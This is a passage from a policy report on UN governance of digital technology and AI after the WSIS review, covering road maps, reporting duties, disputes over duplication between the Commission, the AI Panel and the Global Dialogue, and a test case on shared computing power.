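These additions show what governments found missing from the first version, which UNGIS had prepared quickly. Its officers drafted the text, members and observers had two weeks to comment, and the group submitted it a month before the session. The text drew on an earlier UNGIS table that matched the Compact's commitments with existing WSIS activities. The European Union called the result a "useful first step" and wanted UNGIS to move from mapping to implementation. Switzerland asked for timelines, responsibilities and measurable outcomes, and the United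 Kingdom asked for an analysis of opportunities and challenges. Three days later, nearly all of these requests were in the Commission's draft resolution. Switzerland was well placed to get its wording accepted because its vice-chair had moderated the consultation and, with Brazil's vice-chair, led the informal talks on the draft.

Other requests were left out of the resolution. Switzerland and the United Kingdom supported an informal group of companies, civil society and other stakeholders to advise UNGIS, but ECOSOC did not ask for one. ODET wanted the road map's list of milestones to include the 2027 Global Dialogue in New York as well as the 2026 meeting in Geneva. UNGIS can still add the 2027 Dialogue to the next version.

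ECOSOC also asked for a report on financing digital development. An internal UNGIS task force, led by ITU, is to assess what prevents developing countries from financing it and recommend better funding mechanisms. The task force may also monitor financial commitments, but it has no funds to distribute. The table shows where the main reports go.

| Who reports | On what | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
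| Action-line facilitators | A road map for each action line | The Commission | 2027 session |
| Action-line facilitators | Their work over the past year | The Commission | Before each annual session |
| UNGIS | The updated joint road map | The Commission | Every year |
| The task force on digital finance | Funding gaps and recommendations | The Commission | 2027 session |
| The Internet Governance Forum | Progress on WSIS outcomes | The Commission | Every year |
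| The Inter-Agency Working Group on AI | UN training and other capacity-building on AI | The Global Dialogue | July 2026 |

### The mapping of AI training

The last report in the table did not go through the Commission. In paragraph 86 of resolution 80/173, the General Assembly called on the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI to map the UN's AI capacity-building programmes, identify gaps and address them, for instance through a fellowship for government officials. The group was to consult the action-line facilitators and report to the first Global Dialogue.

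The UN delivered part of this on 7 July 2026, when it launched the UN AI Resource Hub in the plenary on the Dialogue's second day, according to *The First UN Global AI Dialogue*, a participant's account (Richardson, 2026). The Hub is a searchable website of UN activities on AI. Richardson reports that the mapping covers 581 "AI-related mentions" and 508 tools, that the tools are hard to find, and that duplication persists. ITU had described the website before the Dialogue as a portal to nearly 1,000 projects, so it was not entirely new.

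One page of the Hub, hosted by ITU, describes itself as the response to paragraph 86. It is a usable inventory of courses and fellowships, including a UNESCO programme for public officials in Africa and small island states, training for judges, and a funded fellowship for public-sector staff. However, it does not analyse which countries or skills the programmes miss, or identify any fellowship as newly created at the Assembly's request. Neither the page nor Richardson's account mentions a written report to the Dialogue.

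The missing part is harder to pursue when the audience is the Dialogue. When the Commission found the UNGIS road map too thin, it could draft a resolution asking for a better one. The Dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs and has no comparable way to send work back. The Commission could still raise the gaps at the annual briefings by action line facilitators, because ITU and UNESCO are both facilitators and run many of the programmes on the list.

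### The calendar to 2035

Governments have now fixed most of the dates for these reviews:

- 19–23 April 2027: the Commission's thirtieth session, in Geneva, receives the action-line road maps, the updated joint road map and the finance task force's recommendations.
- May 2027: the second Global Dialogue meets in New York, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.
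- Late 2027: the General Assembly reviews the Compact at a high-level meeting during its eighty-second session.
- 2028: the Commission begins to revise its WSIS resolution every two years instead of annually. Its yearly review of progress continues.
- 2035: the General Assembly holds the next overall review of WSIS.

The change in 2028 creates a gap between the new reports and the Commission's next scheduled WSIS resolution. Most of the reports will reach the Commission in April 2027, but the resolution is due a year later, after the Compact's review. Delegates can criticise a weak road map in 2027, but they will have no regular chance to request changes in a WSIS resolution until 2028. ECOSOC did allow exceptions, because the two-year cycle applies "unless otherwise agreed".

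## The dispute over duplication and where AI governance belongs

Almost every government says it wants to avoid duplication. In its 2026 WSIS resolution, ECOSOC warns against it three times but also requests several new reports. Governments agree easily partly because they use "duplication" to mean at least four different problems, and solving one may not help with the others.

### Four meanings of duplication

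The Commission and the Global Dialogue have nearly the same mandate on AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries. Both may discuss the subject, but only the Commission also reviews what the agencies have done about it.

Two bodies can also produce the same output. According to UNGIS, ODET's representative told delegates at the Commission's April 2026 consultation on the joint road map that the Working Group on Digital Technologies had sent the Commission its own map the previous summer. UNGIS had meanwhile drawn up its table matching the Compact's commitments with WSIS activities, even though ITU helps run both groups.

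Reporting is a separate burden. Zhang presented the results of the Commission's April session to a UN science forum in New York on 6 May, according to CSTD (2026), and to ECOSOC on 21 July, in Zhang's *Briefing by Mr. Xian Zhang* (2026). Two speeches take little work, but the work grows when agencies have to report on the same programmes to several audiences. At the April consultation, the European Union warned against "the proliferation of new entities". It also wanted agencies to report regularly to the Commission on their action-line road maps, the WSIS Forum to assess progress on them, and the Internet Governance Forum to contribute to the review.

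Finally, the same few diplomats may have to cover several meetings. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists twelve sessions that governments held on the two new bodies between January and June 2025, and four revised drafts that the co-chairs issued in that period. Three of the sessions were in April, when the Commission also met in Geneva. A large mission can assign someone to such talks full time, but in a small one the same person may also cover health or trade.

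The ambassadors of Albania and Kenya led the twenty-year review of WSIS and wrote the first full text of its outcome, the United Nations' *Zero Draft* (2025). The draft acknowledges that financial, technical and institutional constraints keep many developing countries from participating fully in digital policymaking. In its comments on the draft, Mexico added gaps in infrastructure and connectivity to these constraints. Such gaps also make it harder to join a meeting by video. Holding meetings in the same week, as the UN did in Geneva in July 2026, saves airfares but forces a delegation of one to choose between meetings. Merging two bodies would not help such a delegation much either if the merged body met for as many days as the two had separately.

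### Building on existing bodies

The European Union, Switzerland and Austria want to carry out the Compact through existing institutions as far as possible. Their first premise is that existing mandates already cover the subject. The Commission may study any technology that bears on development, and ITU and UNESCO already run AI programmes. Digital Watch reported that several delegates at the April 2025 session wanted to make the Commission a stronger forum for governments' main digital policy decisions, including those on AI. In the same United Nations draft, the two ambassadors proposed that the Commission review progress on all the Compact's commitments and advise ECOSOC on next steps.

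But a body can have a mandate to discuss AI without having the expertise to assess it. The Commission was free to examine the dangers of advanced AI in 2026, yet its main background report contained only one sentence on severe risks.

Their second premise is that small missions cannot staff more forums. This is true, but much of the work in 2025 was the one-off task of creating the Panel and the Dialogue. The Dialogue now meets for at most two days a year, although months of consultations preceded the first one, and diplomats do not have to attend the Panel's own meetings. If governments had given the same subjects to the Commission, delegates would have had to spend more days there or less time on each subject.

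A third premise is that using one set of institutions makes policy more coherent. The Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network, told the April consultation that coherence could remain "confined to boardrooms in Geneva and New York" unless national ministries also cooperate with each other. Supporters of existing bodies also disagree about which one to use. The European Union wants governments' review of the Compact to stay with the Commission. Jimson Olufuye of the Africa ICT Alliance, a business group, told the General Assembly in December 2025 that he preferred the national and regional offshoots of the Internet Governance Forum. ODET wanted to look beyond WSIS to forums such as the UN science forum where Zhang spoke in May.

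No government or organisation appears to have proposed the Commission as host of the Panel or the Dialogue. In their draft, the Albanian and Kenyan ambassadors welcomed the work under way to create the two bodies. Türkiye edited other parts of the text but left the AI paragraphs unchanged. European governments later voted for the Panel's members. Their objection to new entities is therefore mostly about what the UN might create next and who reviews the results.

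### Dedicated bodies under the General Assembly

The main argument for new bodies is that AI affects every country, so every country should have a seat. Guterres told the Assembly in February 2026 that the Panel would let all states take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Joris de Mooij makes a similar case for the Dialogue in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. He argues that many forums already discuss AI, but the UN combines universal membership with political legitimacy.

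The Commission has only 43 seats, but non-members can speak as observers, and people from 95 countries took part in its April 2026 session. Still, a state that belongs to neither the Commission nor ECOSOC cannot vote on the Commission's drafts in either body. The Dialogue gives such a state an equal place in the discussion but no vote on the result, because the co-chairs write the summary. De Mooij also concedes that when every country takes part, it is hard to get beyond "the lowest common denominator". The second Dialogue will face that problem when its co-chairs seek common understandings.

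Another premise is that the Commission's focus on development is too narrow. In its opening statement at the April session, the secretariat said the Commission exists to ask who benefits from new technology and "who gets left behind" (UNCTAD, *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 29th session*). That question covers much of what poorer countries want from AI policy, but not whether a company has tested a powerful model well enough before releasing it, which matters to countries at every income level.

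Supporters also argue that scientists need distance from governments and agencies. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that UN entities compete for shrinking donor funds and that some lobby governments for positions that would strengthen their own mandates. Governments therefore wanted the UN to provide only administrative support to the Panel. They preferred to draw on the wider group of agencies that work on AI rather than entrust the Panel's secretariat to ODET.

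This is a good reason not to put the Panel inside an agency with programmes of its own to promote, but the separation is incomplete. ODET coordinates the Panel's secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO, and the same three organisations reviewed the candidates for membership. Oweke also notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. His former bloc had wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries refused because they feared political influence. The developing countries had a point too, because governments may ignore findings on questions they didn't help choose.

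The case for a separate Panel is stronger than the case for a separate Dialogue. The Commission had no independent scientific group whose work the Panel could duplicate, but it was already a forum where governments discussed AI.

### A small role for the UN

The United States objects in principle to UN governance of AI. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission told the General Assembly in February 2026 that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She said the United States would not hand authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and criticised the selection of the Panel as opaque. *US Mission to the UN takes aim at human rights*, by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, lists a related US position that no international body can impose global rules that constrain AI.

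Neither new body can dictate anything, so the American concern makes more sense as a concern about precedent. When the Assembly adopted the WSIS review in December 2025, the US delegate objected to international organisations setting a standard that "legitimizes international governance of the Internet", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025). The delegate also opposed the text's references to the Compact and the Panel. Brazil resisted the Commission's wording on technology transfer for a similar reason, since wording from early texts tends to be reused in later ones.

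The US delegate also argued that "more bureaucracy" would not spread the benefits of AI, and gave the planned AI fellowship and research programme as examples. India's delegate said in the same meeting that these programmes could be a "game-changer" for developing countries. Neither delegate offered evidence, and the programmes have barely begun, so it is too early to judge them.

Moving AI to the Commission would not satisfy the United States. At the Commission's April 2025 session, the United States called for a vote, the first in twenty years of WSIS reviews there, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the US retreat from the UN endangers the future*. In April 2026, it made a "general statement" before the Commission adopted its WSIS text, in which the Commission welcomes the Panel and the Dialogue. The CSTD report on the session records the statement but not its content.

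Some industry and policy groups accept a UN role but want to limit it. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, told the UN in 2025 that the Dialogue should let countries exchange good practice without promoting particular rules, because countries' interests differ too much. It suggested holding the Dialogue alongside an existing event such as the Internet Governance Forum. It also suggested that ODET first list related UN work to avoid repeating it, and included the Commission's data governance group among the efforts to complement. Stricter rules would affect the companies CCIA represents, so they have an interest in a forum that does not promote rules.

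In *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role*, Nabil (2025) argues that the UN cannot enforce AI rules and should leave most decisions to national governments. Nabil is at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation in Washington but writes in a personal capacity. He proposes that existing agencies handle AI within their own fields, with a small office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate them. He also wants the UN to avoid repeating the work of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. But agreements among like-minded states do little for a country that is not invited, and Nabil sees the Dialogue as useful for smaller developing countries that other forums tend to leave out.

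Governments adopted much of what the two submissions recommended, so the remaining disagreement is over whether participants in the Dialogue should ever try to agree on anything.

### Development first

Many developing countries care less about which body discusses AI than about what they get from it. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (2026) sets out this view. Its author, Danish, is a programme officer at the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries. Most of these countries lack the infrastructure and skills to use AI well, yet they supply data and labour to companies elsewhere that keep most of the profit. Danish wants the Panel to measure how much value leaves developing countries in this way and to study how more of it could stay there.

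Poor countries also have an interest in safety, because a failure in a widely used model would harm them too. A focus on access alone could leave the countries that build powerful systems to set the rules for them. Governments seem to recognise this. At a February 2026 meeting of diplomats, summarised in the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), they reportedly did not want to choose between innovation and safety, or between development and human rights.

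In December 2025 India and the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, regretted that the WSIS outcome left out "common but differentiated responsibilities". This principle holds that all states share responsibility for a problem, but those with more resources, or a larger part in causing it, must do more. India called the omission a "dangerous precedent".

The principle is best known from climate agreements, where past emissions give poorer countries a strong claim. The claim is less obvious for AI, since building a model does not by itself make another country worse off. Danish's argument about data and labour would strengthen the claim if the Panel could show how large the losses are. The United States rejects any such obligation and insists that technology be shared only on "voluntary and mutually agreed terms".

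Danish also argues that overlapping forums push developing countries' priorities aside, and asks the Panel to map all the forums and look for conflicts. The argument is plausible, because rich countries can afford to attend every forum. The proposal is weaker, because the Panel is supposed to assess AI and surveying forums would take its experts away from that work. The agencies also already map UN activity.

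India's most practical complaint was that the WSIS commitments on finance and technology transfer remained, in its delegate's words, "largely procedural and deferred to future assessments". Better coordination among the bodies would not fix this, because it does not in itself provide funds.

### UN80 and the next Secretary-General

Budget cuts have made the argument about duplication more urgent. Guterres launched UN80, a programme to cut costs and review the UN's mandates and structure, in March 2025. Switzerland cited UN80 at the Commission's April 2026 consultation as a reason to avoid overlap. The UN Secretariat had warned the Assembly in December 2025 that it could carry out the new tasks in the WSIS outcome only if it had enough cash. It estimated that the tasks would cost about $1.4 million.

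UN80 could affect how many staff ODET and UNCTAD can devote to this work, but the Secretary-General cannot merge the Commission with the AI bodies on his own, because governments created all of them and would have to agree.

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. His successor will take over ODET and the staffing of both AI bodies, and will probably propose the next group of Panel members when the current terms end in early 2029. A Secretary-General who gave ODET less prominence could shift influence back toward ITU and UNESCO without changing any mandates.

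### A test case: access to computing power

Suppose a low-income country wants its universities and companies to develop AI models in local languages. Training a large model takes a data centre with many specialised chips. The country cannot afford its own, so it asks the UN to help it share one with its neighbours.

The Panel could examine who has computing power, what it costs and which sharing schemes have worked. Danish has asked it to study the financing of data centres for this purpose. Some of this research would repeat UNCTAD's work on the AI divide in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*. But a government negotiating with a supplier may find the Panel's independent evidence more useful. The Panel could not recommend that anyone grant the request.

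At the Dialogue, the country's minister could look for partners and try to get shared computing listed among the priorities for the second meeting's common understandings. Participants at the February 2026 diplomats' meeting thought the UN was well placed to explore shared infrastructure that no country could build alone. The Dialogue adds something the Panel cannot provide, because only governments can commit to a joint project.

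The agencies could help the country plan the facility and train people to use it, and this is where they are most likely to repeat each other's work. UNESCO's readiness assessment and an UNCTAD review of the country's innovation policy would cover some of the same topics, so officials might have to describe the same universities and power supply twice. Because the agencies compete for donors, each has a reason to offer its own assessment even when another agency's would do.

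In paragraph 24 of the 2026 WSIS text, which the Commission drafted, ECOSOC encourages partnerships that give developing countries access to computing power, open AI models and training data. The wording builds on General Assembly resolution 80/173, so developing countries gain little from having it in a second text. The Commission's review is more useful because it lets delegates check what has been done, which the Dialogue does not. In April 2027 they could ask the agencies what they have done about computing access, and whether the task force on digital finance has found a way to pay for it.

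The work therefore overlaps most in the agencies' assessments and in the texts, and much less in the main tasks of the Panel, the Dialogue and the Commission. The larger problem is that none of those three has a fund for computing power, so the country would still need a development bank, a company or another government to supply it. The country would have to send people to the Commission in Geneva in April 2027 and to the Dialogue in New York on 3–4 May to make its case in person.
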